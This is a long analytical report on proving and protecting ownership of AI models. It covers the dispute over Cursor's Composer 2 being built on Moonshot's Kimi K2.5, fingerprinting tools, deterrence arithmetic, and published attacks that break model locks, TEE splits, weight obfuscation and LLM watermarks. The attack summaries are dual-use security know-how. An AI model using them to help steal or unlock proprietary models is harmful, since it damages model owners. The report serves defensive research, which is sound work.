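The American company Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models and over a million daily users. On 19 March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2. The company said it had continued training a base model and then applied reinforcement learning. It didn't say whose base model it was, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) noted in a letter to Anysphere in April.

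The answer came out within hours. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that sits between an application and a server and records what passes between them. One request contained the model's internal name, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Fynn posted the name online and suggested that Cursor should "at least rename the model ID". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5. Fynn thought the gap was probably an oversight, and Cursor soon closed it.

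According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Moonshot employees made the discovery by examining the model. The other accounts credit an outside developer, Fynn, whose post the Moonshot employees seem to have followed up. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, posted later on 19 March that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. Du also complained that Moonshot had received no payment.

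Moonshot seemed to have a strong case under its licence. Anyone may use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must credit it prominently in the product. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) puts Cursor's reported revenue above that threshold, and Cursor's interface said only "Composer 2". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence of the earlier Kimi K2, which also applies this requirement to products with more than 100 million monthly users. It covers anything derived from the model too, so retraining wouldn't have released Cursor from the duty.

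The accusation lasted about a day. On 20 March Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor on the launch and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced by the software developer Willison, 2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and, according to Dataconomy, that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained that it had done best in an internal comparison of candidates. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the same base for the next version, Composer 2.5.

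Moonshot's statement settles whether Cursor had permission to use the model but doesn't mention the credit that the licence requires. VentureBeat thinks Cursor may not have met that requirement at first, but the partnership may equally have waived it.

This did not involve a watermark. If Moonshot had put a trigger set into Kimi K2.5, anyone with a Cursor account could have tried the triggers on Composer 2, and a match would have been good evidence. But Moonshot would first have needed a reason to try Cursor, or a habit of testing every new coding model. Here the reason came from a gap that the previous version didn't have. A company that wanted to hide its base model could easily avoid leaving such a gap.

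Moonshot might still have come to suspect Cursor in another way. Cursor had admitted to starting from a base model, and VentureBeat describes how few open models were strong enough for the job. Someone at Moonshot could have guessed that Cursor had used its model, and then compared the tokenizers. A match would be weaker evidence than it sounds, since anybody can reuse a published tokenizer without using the weights released with it.

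Composer 2 did come from Moonshot's model, as suspected, but Cursor had permission to use it through a business arrangement that a senior Moonshot employee apparently didn't know about. Even a perfect ownership test would not have corrected the mistake, because it can only show that one model descends from another. Suppose that 100 products descend from an open model and 95 of them comply with its licence. A perfect test would flag all 100, and accusing every flagged product's maker of misuse would be wrong in 95 cases. An owner who licenses a model through partners should therefore check the partners' records before making an accusation, and preferably before running a test.

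### Two earlier leaks and copies

Misuse was easier to suspect in the miqu and Llama3-V cases of 2024, because whoever held the copy published it and anyone could compare its answers with those of the suspected source.

The leaked miqu file reportedly carried a watermark, but the watermark can't have alerted Mistral to the leak, because somebody has to have a file before they can test it. It could have helped identify the leaker if Mistral had given each early customer a different mark. Mistral's chief executive did trace the leak to an employee of one such customer, but that doesn't establish that Mistral used the watermark to do so.

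Both cases ended with an admission, but we can infer little from them about a thief who wants to make money quietly. Such a thief has good reason to keep the weights on a private server instead of uploading them for everyone to examine.

### Where an owner can look

How easily an owner can find a copy depends mostly on where it runs.

| Where the copy runs | What an outsider can do without help | Example |
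| --- | --- | --- |
| On a public repository | Download the weights and compare them | miqu, Llama3-V |
| Behind an API open to paying customers | Send secret inputs and check the answers | A service that resells access to models |
| Inside a product under another name | Send inputs, but only through the product's own instructions and filters | Composer 2 |
| Inside a company, for its own staff | Nothing | A system that summarises customer calls |

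A model's owner can check public weights for copies without waiting for a suspicion. AWM, which lines up two models' weights before comparing them, takes under 30 seconds a pair. Comparing one model with 10,000 others would take less than three and a half days on a single graphics card, not counting downloads. The tests of AWM can't rule out a false alarm rate of 3%, which would be 300 of the 10,000 models, so the owner would need a second, independent test for those that matched. The dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu model came from Alibaba's Qwen also concerned published weights.

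An owner can also search for copies among query services, since sending 100 trigger inputs costs very little. Products are harder to test because the operator may add instructions to every conversation or send different requests to different models. A failed test may therefore mean only that the copied model never received the trigger in its original form.

Use inside companies is hidden even when nobody tries to hide it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months in 2026 investigating how American companies use Chinese open models. In their joint report, they describe how people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They found that such models are widely used but that much of the use "is hard to track".

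According to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026), Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. An outsider could type something into the assistant, but only Airbnb's own systems supply the other model's inputs. DoorDash, a food delivery company, reported 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run.

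Payments do not reveal misuse either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. That is normal for open models, which are free to download, and the inquiry concerned national security rather than licences. But a company breaching a licence would look the same from outside. The committees learned these details from company documents and briefings, which a model's owner usually has no power to demand.

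The inquiry doesn't provide the missing rate, because the committees chose three companies they already had reasons to ask about rather than taking a sample. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, consider even ordinary use of open models "inherently hard" to measure. Unauthorised use must be harder, since the user also has a motive to hide it. An owner could measure part of the problem by placing disguised copies of their own model in public repositories and query services, then counting how many their search finds. The result would cover only the places they know how to search.

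### Searching by resemblance

Owners would rely less on luck to suspect misuse if they could sort large collections of models by which models they were built from. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Models don't have passports* with two tools, one from the network equipment maker Cisco and one from VAIL, a company that fingerprints models. They work for those companies, so they were testing their own products. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents whether it built each one from Qwen weights, Meta's Llama weights or its own.

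Cisco's tool compares model weights, using a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL's tool passes fixed inputs through each model and builds a fingerprint from the output scores, using a catalogue of 1,159 models.

1. Find the models in the catalogue most similar to each Nemotron model, the closest 15 with Cisco's tool and the closest 100 with VAIL's.
2. Work out what share of these neighbours are Qwen models.
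3. Compare that share with the share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue.

| What the Nemotron models started from | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by responses (VAIL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Any model (Qwen's share of the catalogue) | 12.0% | 14.9% |

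Both tools put the three groups in the right order. If the labels were unrelated to the resemblance, randomly reshuffling them would produce an ordering this clear only once or twice in 100,000 tries. A model therefore keeps traces of its ancestry after another company retrains it and releases it under a new name.

The trace is much less useful for accusing a particular model. With Cisco's tool, the Qwen share for individual models ranged from 7% to 33%, both among those that started from Qwen and among those that started from NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's tool, the ranges were 0% to 54% and 1% to 38%, respectively. An owner who knew only that a third of a model's neighbours were Qwen models couldn't tell which group it belonged to. This is partly because the study measured resemblance to a whole family. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent, as AWM does, should work better.

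NVIDIA's own models were no closer than average to Qwen in their weights, but closer than average in their responses. One possible explanation is that NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of its training text, so its models learned to respond like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from chance or from differences between the two catalogues. They conclude that a resemblance can justify further inquiry but doesn't prove that one model was derived from another. For proof, they would require official documentation that names the parent model, a check of the saved weights, or an authoritative analysis by a third party.

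Neither tool would have found Composer 2. Cisco's needs the weights, and VAIL's needs the raw scores for each possible next token, which the maker of a coding product has no reason to show users. Tools like these make it easier to search models whose weights or scores are public, but misuse in other models still comes to light through slips, leaks and insiders.

### From suspicion to deterrence

Suspicion is only the first of four steps that an owner has to get through. They must also gain enough access to run a test, the test must come out positive, and a court, a platform or the thief must then provide a remedy. The chance of all four is the product of the separate chances, if each number assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures here are invented for illustration:

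0.5 (suspicion) × 0.8 (access) × 0.9 (positive test) × 0.5 (remedy) = 0.18

An owner with these chances would get a remedy against fewer than one thief in five. Now suppose a thief expects to gain *G* and would have to pay a penalty *P* if the owner got through all four steps. The thief expects to lose money overall only if

0.18 × *P* > *G*,  that is, *P* > 5.6 × *G*

Making a thief return the gain isn't enough to deter theft, because the thief keeps it the 82% of the time they aren't caught. The thief would have to pay about 4.6 times the gain on top of returning it.

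| Change to the example | Chance of all four steps | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| The test never misses a copy | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| The owner always gets access | 0.225 | 4.4 |
| The owner always suspects the thief | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| A positive test always leads to a remedy | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| The owner suspects one thief in ten | 0.036 | 28 |

A perfect test hardly helps, because the test was already the strongest step. Most research on watermarks and fingerprints aims to improve the test's probability of success, the only one of the four probabilities that experiments directly measure. In the example, suspicion and remedy matter equally because both start at 0.5. In practice, suspicion could be far less likely when the use is hidden, and the last row shows the effect. If its probability were 0.1, the owner would succeed only 10% of the time,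 even with a perfect test, certain access and a guaranteed remedy.

Averages also hide how much the odds depend on what a thief chooses to do with the model. Suppose that half of thieves publish it, and the owner suspects them 90% of the time and always gets access. The other half use it privately, and the owner suspects them 10% of the time and then gets access in 60% of cases. The average chances are still 0.5 for suspicion and 0.8 for access. But with the same test and remedy as before, the public thief faces a 40.5% chance of a remedy and the private thief 2.7%. A penalty of 5.6 times the gain would easily deter the public thief, for whom 2.5 times is enough, but deterring the private thief would take 37 times. Lederer and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger for private use than for published copies, and a thief who understands these odds will keep the model private if the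 business allows it.

The calculation leaves out damage to the thief's reputation, which a company with a name to protect may fear more than a lawsuit. Fynn's post about Composer 2 had 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat, and Cursor promised to name the base of its next model even though Moonshot had confirmed that nothing was stolen. This kind of deterrence requires only suspicion and publicity. It also harms innocent companies, and it doesn't deter anonymous uploaders.

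It leaves out a larger loss, which is what the owner loses before discovery. Even if a successful remedy repaid the whole loss, an owner with these odds would recover only 18% of it on average. Some losses can't be repaid at all. A remedy against the person who leaked a model doesn't recall the copies that other people have already downloaded, and the House committees made the same point to Anysphere about capabilities released as open weights. A large enough penalty might make up for late discovery if the owner is worried mainly about lost sales, but discovery a year later may be of little use to an owner worried that a thief will strip out the model's safeguards.

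## Whether a lock holds once the thief has the model

A lock prevents misuse only if the stolen copy really is useless, and whether it is depends on what else the thief has.

### Three attackers

A query-only attacker can send inputs to a protected model and read its answers, but has no access to the model file. A keyless thief has the complete locked file but not the secret that makes it work. An authorised customer has both the file and the secret from the owner, but wants something the licence forbids, such as an unlocked copy to sell.

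Few designers build a lock to stop all three kinds of attacker. LymphNode is meant for query-only attackers, and HPNN and Deep-Lock for keyless thieves. A lock can keep out a query-only attacker in one test and fail against a keyless thief in another without the two results contradicting each other.

Researchers have disagreed about attacks on Fan and colleagues' passport layers partly because they assumed different attackers. Yan and co-workers attacked the layers by rescaling neurons and flipping the signs of weights, and assumed that the attacker had the genuine passport. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, reject that assumption as unrealistic. It is unrealistic for a thief who steals the model without the passport, but a customer does have the passport, because in the version that works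 as a lock the owner supplies it with the model.

Authorised customers are the hardest to stop because the model has to work for them. They may not need to break the lock if they can copy the model while it is unlocked. *SoK*, a review of the security of AI models on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes several tools that do this. Some apps encrypt the model file but have to decrypt it before use, and the tools copy the decrypted model from the phone's memory. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks practical for people who run the app on their own phone. Recovering a model is harder if the developer uses custom encryption or unusual software.

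Alam and Mukhopadhyay say that Deep-Lock never leaves the unlocked model in memory because it decrypts the weights again for each query. But the software must hold the correct weights while it computes with them, so a customer who controls the machine has a chance to copy them at every query, unless the computation happens in protected hardware.

### What the locked weights are worth

A keyless thief often has some data of the right kind, and fine-tuning the locked model on it may restore some accuracy. But the thief could also use that data without the stolen model, by training a new network or fine-tuning a public one. An attack on a lock matters only if the stolen weights add something:

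value of the stolen weights = accuracy with the weights and the data − best accuracy with the data alone

The result of an attack is hard to interpret without the last number. Alam and Mukhopadhyay report that HPNN's designers gave an attacker 10% of the training data to fine-tune a locked model. The attacker reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. When Alam and Mukhopadhyay tried a similar attack on Deep-Lock, accuracy was no better than guessing, which they present as an advantage over HPNN.

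The comparison doesn't show whether HPNN's locked weights helped the thief, because Alam and Mukhopadhyay give no figure for a new network trained on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. If a new network reached 78% accuracy, the locked weights would have given the thief almost no advantage, and the lock would have held. If it reached only 60%, the weights would have added over 18 points.

Their own result has a similar gap. A new network trained on 5,000 images does much better than guessing, so a thief who could not get Deep-Lock's encrypted weights to work would train a new one instead. At best, a lock makes the stolen weights useless, but the thief can still train as good a model as their own data allows. A lock is therefore most useful to an owner whose data is hard to get.

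### Forged passports

Chen and colleagues tested passport layers against a thief who lacks the key and has at most 10% of the training data. The thief doesn't know the scale and shift values that each passport layer applies, but doesn't need the owner's values if other values work just as well.

Fan and colleagues argued that retraining would not find such values, because the scale factors rarely change sign during training. To check whether other values existed, Chen and colleagues first gave the scale factors of a ResNet-18 new signs and retrained it on all of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. They then attached a small network to the scale factors, which made it easier for training to change the signs when data was scarce.

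| Protected model | Images | Genuine passport | Forged, 10% of data | Forged, 2% of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 5 passport layers | CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 88.16% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | CIFAR-100 | 75.05% | 73.26% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, 18 passport layers | CIFAR-10 | 94.81% | 92.11% | not reported |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | Caltech-256 | 55.43% | 47.85% | not reported |

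The loss was under two percentage points in many of the settings Chen and colleagues tested, but it reached 2.7 points when all 18 layers had passports and 7.6 points on Caltech-256, a harder collection with 256 classes. Their summary, which puts the loss at under two points, therefore does not cover all their results.

The attack was compared with a simpler one that adjusts the scale and shift directly, but not with a new network trained on the same data. The simpler attack reached 64.82% accuracy on the AlexNet with 2% of the data, almost 20 points less. Even without the second comparison, the stolen weights were clearly valuable, because 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 pictures, or 100 per class, and a new AlexNet trained on so few would fall far short of 84%.

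A thief is unlikely to have the owner's training images, so Chen and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 images for the owner and 10,000 for the thief. The owner's model scored 93.12%, while the thief's version scored 92.17% with all 10,000 images and 90.07% with 4,000. A thief can easily spot the passport layers by their missing parameters, so Chen and colleagues suggest that a secret key could determine where those layers go.

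### Models that work on only one kind of data

Non-transferable learning trains a model to fail outside an authorised domain. It uses no key, so anyone with the model file has the same access as an authorised customer. In early tests, the protection survived fine-tuning on up to 30% of the authorised data, but in 2024 an attack called TransNTL broke it with less than 10%. Both tests assumed the same kind of attacker, and TransNTL succeeded by using a better method. The protected models also did badly on slightly altered authorised pictures, and when TransNTL repaired this fault, accuracy on the unauthorised domain came back too.

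Hong, Xiang and Liu ran 15 attacks against five protection methods in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025). Their main test used two everyday picture collections, CIFAR and STL, one as the authorised domain and the other as the unauthorised. An ordinary model trained on the authorised domain classified 65.7% of the unauthorised pictures correctly. The table shows how much of that accuracy the most successful attack of each type recovered using 10% of the training data.

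| Method | Before any attack | Fine-tuning on authorised pictures | Fine-tuning on labelled unauthorised pictures | Adapting to unlabelled unauthorised pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTL, the original method | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain, from *Say No to Freeloader* | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

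Every method failed against at least one attack. SOPHON was designed to resist fine-tuning on unauthorised data, yet it did worst on that test. It also lowered accuracy for authorised users by almost 19 points. CUTI-domain resisted this kind of fine-tuning well but not the other two types of attack.

The results for labelled unauthorised pictures are the hardest to interpret, because a thief who has such pictures could train a new network on them, and Hong and colleagues give no figure for that. The other two attacks are better evidence that the locked weights were valuable, since the thief had no labels for the domain they wanted to use. The benchmark is not wholly independent, because members of the same group had invented both the H-NTL defence and the TransNTL attack, but H-NTL lost more to TransNTL than any other defence did.

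Keeping the weights on a server doesn't fully solve the problem. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only query the model, and who has 1% of the authorised pictures and some unlabelled unauthorised ones. The attacker trains a separate network to redraw the unauthorised pictures in the style of the authorised ones while keeping the object recognisable, then sends the results to the model. Making the model tamper-proof would not help, because the attacker never changes it.

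With CIFAR-10 as the authorised domain, the attack raised accuracy on STL-10 from 9.0% to 64.7% for a CUTI-domain model and from 9.8% to 61.4% for an NTL model. The full attack uses the probabilities that the model returns, but hiding them would give the owner little protection. A simpler version that ignores the model's output while learning to redraw the pictures still reached 64.0% and 59.6%.

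The attack was much less effective on VisDA, where the domains are computer-generated and real pictures of objects, raising accuracy only from 10.0% to 25.4% and from 6.7% to 21.7%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the larger difference between the domains. If they are right, the protection is weakest when the domains are similar. That may be when an owner needs it most, since pictures from a direct competitor's scanner probably look much like the owner's.

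### Splitting a model between a TEE and a graphics processor

To stop an authorised customer from copying an unlocked model, the owner can run it in a TEE on the customer's device, where the customer can use the key but never read it. This can be slow, because a model normally runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which does matrix multiplications quickly, whereas most TEEs belong to the slower main processor. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that running a whole model in such a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Some recent GPUs have confidential modes, but in June 2024 Nvidia's H100, which has one, cost about $30,000, while a powerful consumer card without one cost under $2,000.

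Designers therefore split the model, running a small part that they consider sensitive in the TEE and the rest on the GPU, where a thief can read it. Different designs put the first layers, the middle layers, the last layers, the largest weights or the non-linear steps in the TEE. Designers tested these splits by checking that a thief who had only the exposed part could do little better than one who could only query the model.

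Li and colleagues repeated the test with a better-equipped thief. Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, which a thief can also download. Their thief combined the public model with the exposed part of the private one and its answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the training set. The stolen models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those stolen from a model kept entirely inside a TEE. With no protection, they were 4.57 times as accurate, so the worst split gave almost no protection.

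Li and colleagues blame the practice of training a model first and splitting it afterwards, which may spread what it learned from private data over all the weights, so that no small part contains the secret. With TEESlice, the owner splits first, leaving a public model unchanged on the GPU and training small private additions to run in the TEE, then shrinking them as far as accuracy allows. The exposed weights are then ones that anybody can download. In Li and colleagues' tests, this gave the same protection as running the whole model in the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation. It suits an owner who builds on a public model, but not one who trained the whole model privately.

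### Disguising the weights

Another way to use the GPU is to give it all the large weight matrices in disguise. To multiply a layer's inputs *X* by its weights *W*, the TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix *W̃*, the GPU returns *XW̃*, and the TEE recovers *XW* from the result.

Removing the disguise has to be cheap. Adding a matrix *R* of random numbers would hide *W* well, and the TEE could then subtract *XR* from the GPU's answer. But computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so the TEE might as well have done the whole job. Designers have mostly used four cheaper disguises:

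- shuffling the columns of *W*
- multiplying each column by a secret number
- adding a sparse mask, which changes only a few of the entries
- adding a low-rank mask, the product of two thin matrices, which the TEE can subtract in two small multiplications

In 2025 Wang and co-workers published *Game of Arrows*, which showed that shuffling and scaling leave the direction of each column intact. For example, the column (3, 4) multiplied by 2 becomes (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's columns only slightly, so a thief can match each disguised column to the most similar one in the public model and undo the shuffle. They called this attack ArrowMatch and proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which also adds a secret multiple of a shared vector *v* to each column:

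*w̄ᵢ* = *pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*

If *v* is (5, −1), *p* is 2 and *q* is 1, then (3, 4) becomes 2(3, 4) + 1(5, −1) = (11, 7), which points in a different direction. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attack that ignored the disguised weights. Wang and co-workers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe would take too long to solve.

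*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) refuted the argument that ArrowCloak's security rests on LWE, and broke the scheme. ArrowCloak's designers needed to show that any fast way of breaking it would also solve LWE. Instead, they rewrote the recovery of the weights in a form that resembles LWE, which proves nothing about difficulty because an easy problem can look like a special case of a hard one. Chiang and co-workers had pointed out a flaw in the same argument in July but did not try to recover a model.

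The break works because ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same vector, and in a matrix with hundreds of columns that shared direction is statistically detectable. Once the thief has estimated it, they can ignore it and compare the columns with the public model's in all other directions, where the similarity remains.

The attack needs only the public model and the disguised weights, and it requires no queries or data. On six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 points of the originals'.

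Liu and colleagues also tried more shared vectors. With 64 of them, a recovered language model agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. But the TEE's work grows with the number of vectors. For a square matrix with *n* columns and a mask built from *r* vectors, removing the mask takes about 2*r*/*n* times as much arithmetic as the multiplication offloaded to the GPU. With 768 columns, that is 0.3% for one vector and 133% for 512, so with 512 vectors the TEE would do less arithmetic if it did the multiplication itself.

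A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, asked whether a cleverer mixture of the four disguises might work. They proved that every affordable mixture can be written as

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the shuffle. An attack on this general form is therefore an attack on all of them.

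The Collapse attack assumes that the thief owns the device and has the public model and labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the training set. Many schemes regularly change how they disguise the weights so that the thief can't study one version for long. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing several disguises of the same weights and cancelling out their differences.

Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over ten combinations of model and task, and included the comparison that Deep-Lock's designers left out.

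| What the thief fine-tunes on the same 1% of data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The disguised weights as they are | 40% to 41% |
| The public model | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse, five published schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse, general form | 90.0% |
| The owner's undisguised weights | 91.1% |

Collapse makes the disguised weights worth about 28 points, nearly as much as the originals, although in the first row they are a worse starting point than the free public model. The five published schemes include ArrowCloak. The experiments used only classification tasks and models of up to 1.54 billion weights, so they don't directly cover large chatbots, though nothing in the method depends on small size.

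Zhou and colleagues then added two disguises that mix columns with each other and rows with each other. Collapse averaged 62.2% against these, about the same as fine-tuning the public model. They say they did not adapt the attack to the new disguises, and they do not claim general security. When ArrowCloak was new, it did equally well against ArrowMatch, but it held for about a year.

All three attacks rely on knowing which public model the private one was derived from. They would not work in this form against a developer who trained a model from scratch and published no related model.

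### A stronger claim, and the hardware beneath it

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for a different disguise. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices, which mixes all the rows and columns together. It also disguises the non-linear steps, so the GPU can run the whole model without stopping. The TEE disguises the input at the start and recovers the answer at the end.

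Mao and colleagues give an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Such a proof doesn't depend on a problem being slow to solve, so it would hold however powerful the thief's computers were. Zhou and colleagues' general form doesn't include this disguise, and they didn't attack it. Cryptographers should still check the proof carefully, since ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument.

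The protection makes the model 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected one, but still eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. Schemes that return to the TEE at every layer spend most of their running time computing there or moving data in and out. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of a language model took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak, about six of them on the GPU.

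Mao and colleagues aim for Amulet to give the device's owner no advantage over someone who can only send queries. Amulet is not meant to stop, and does not stop, a customer from training a student model on its answers.

All these designs also assume that the TEE is secure. Li and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and physical attacks that disturb a chip with voltage changes or electromagnetic pulses. Zhou and colleagues also exclude side channels. The assumption is weakest here because the attacker owns the device and can take it apart. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers worked out the architecture of models on a phone from its power use, though those models were not in a TEE.

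Server hardware has similar weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD TEEs using equipment that costs under $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a TEE protects a model better against theft over a network than against a determined customer who runs it on their own server.

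### Who has tested the locks

Of the eleven access control schemes that Lederer and colleagues tabulated in 2023, only five had experimental evidence of robustness, all of it from the schemes' own designers. Outsiders have since tested several types of locks. Chen and colleagues broke passport layers, Li and colleagues retested early schemes that keep part of the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and two separate teams broke schemes that disguise the weights within two months of each other. Non-transferable learning now has a common benchmark, although its makers also include their own method in the comparison.

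Some locks have been tested more thoroughly than others. The device-bound patch and LymphNode date from 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test them. The evidence that Deep-Lock resists fine-tuning still comes mainly from its designers' own experiment, which lacks the comparison with a new network. Few tests of any lock use models as large as those companies now sell.

The published breaks may also make locks look worse than they are, because researchers who fail to break a lock have less to publish. But several of the broken schemes had appeared at leading security and machine learning conferences, with tests in which they resisted the attacks known at the time. Such a test is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, so an owner should plan for a better attack appearing after the model is stolen. The owner can quickly change the defences of an online service but can't add a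 stronger lock to a stolen file.

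## Whether proof of ownership holds when the accused disputes it

A thief who tries to break a model's lock can see immediately whether the model works, but someone else runs the test for a watermark or fingerprint, and the owner must then convince a third party that the result means theft. Most published tests assume that the suspect's service answers the owner's queries normally and that the owner chose those queries honestly. In a real dispute, both sides have reasons to cheat, and even honest parties can disagree about what a high score proves.

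### A host that hides the evidence

Researchers began removing marks soon after others invented them. The string of bits that Uchida and colleagues used as a mark survived fine-tuning and heavy pruning. But in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the team that broke ArrowCloak) regard marks in the weights as easy to erase with other kinds of retraining. Designers of marks for language models mostly tested them against changes that honest users also make, such as fine-tuning, merging models or changing the instructions.

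A thief who runs a stolen language model on a private server can do more, because they control every answer that leaves it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes from that position. Their thief has the complete weights and knows the published method for making the secret queries, but not the queries themselves. The owner can only query the thief's service. The thief also has no other model as good as the stolen one. A thief with such a model could use it to reword every answer, but would have little reason to steal another.

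Nasery and colleagues tested eight watermarking schemes and two fingerprinting schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They measured the share of secret queries that no longer gave the expected answer and how much accuracy the models lost on four standard benchmarks.

| What the owner tests for | Schemes | Weakness | Secret queries defeated | Accuracy lost, relative to the original |
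| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answers that the model has memorised | 6 | The owner looks for particular words, and the model is usually overconfident about them | 94% to 100% | Mostly about 5%, at most about 10% |
| Answers to queries found by automated search | 3 | The queries look like gibberish | 100% | Almost none |
| A statistical pattern in answers on one subject | 1 | The pattern leaks into other answers | 65% | 8% |

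These percentages count failed queries, and an owner can still have strong evidence when most queries fail. In the last row, 35 of every 100 answers still passed the watermark test at the 1% significance level. An unrelated model should pass about one time in 100, so 35 passes would be overwhelming evidence if the answers are roughly independent. Chain&Hash, one of the six schemes in the first row, trains a model to answer unusual questions with randomly chosen words. When the owner accepted the chosen word anywhere in the answer, a strong attack defeated 95% of 128 queries, leaving about six matches. If an unrelated model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing each word, it would match six or more about five times in a billion. The owner has no such evidence when every query fails, as happened with several schemes.

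The attacks act on queries and answers while the service runs, and they do not remove the mark from the weights. An owner who obtained the weights could run the model without the thief's filters and should find the mark intact. The problem is therefore worst when the owner can reach the model only through an API, which is the case black-box marks are designed for.

Owners can respond by accepting looser matches. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack defeated every query when the owner required an exact match, but only 38% when the owner looked for a keyword. A stronger attack defeated 87.5% of queries under keyword matching. Looser matching also makes an unrelated model more likely to match. Training the mark more lightly makes the model less confident about its secret answers, but this doesn't solve the problem because ordinary fine-tuning then erases the mark more easily.

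Nasery and colleagues tested chatbots, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They also left out schemes that need access to the model's weights.

### Marks designed for a hostile host

Nasery and colleagues recommend secret queries that look like ordinary ones and secret answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise against tests that rely on word-for-word recall and against marks that a thief can discover by prompting the model.

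iSeal, which Xiong and colleagues published in November 2025, was an early reply to the threat of a hostile host. It also considers two thieves who cooperate. One learns a secret query during a lawsuit and passes it to the other, who trains a stolen copy to forget the answer. The scheme works in four steps.

1. A registration authority picks some ordinary sentences and a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16³² (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) different keys. The key determines an encoder, a small program that turns text into unreadable code.
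2. The owner trains the model to turn the encoded sentences back into the originals, with redundant symbols added so that a damaged answer can be repaired. Compact discs use the same kind of error correction.
3. In a dispute, the judge encodes a sentence, sends the code to the suspect service and repairs the answer.
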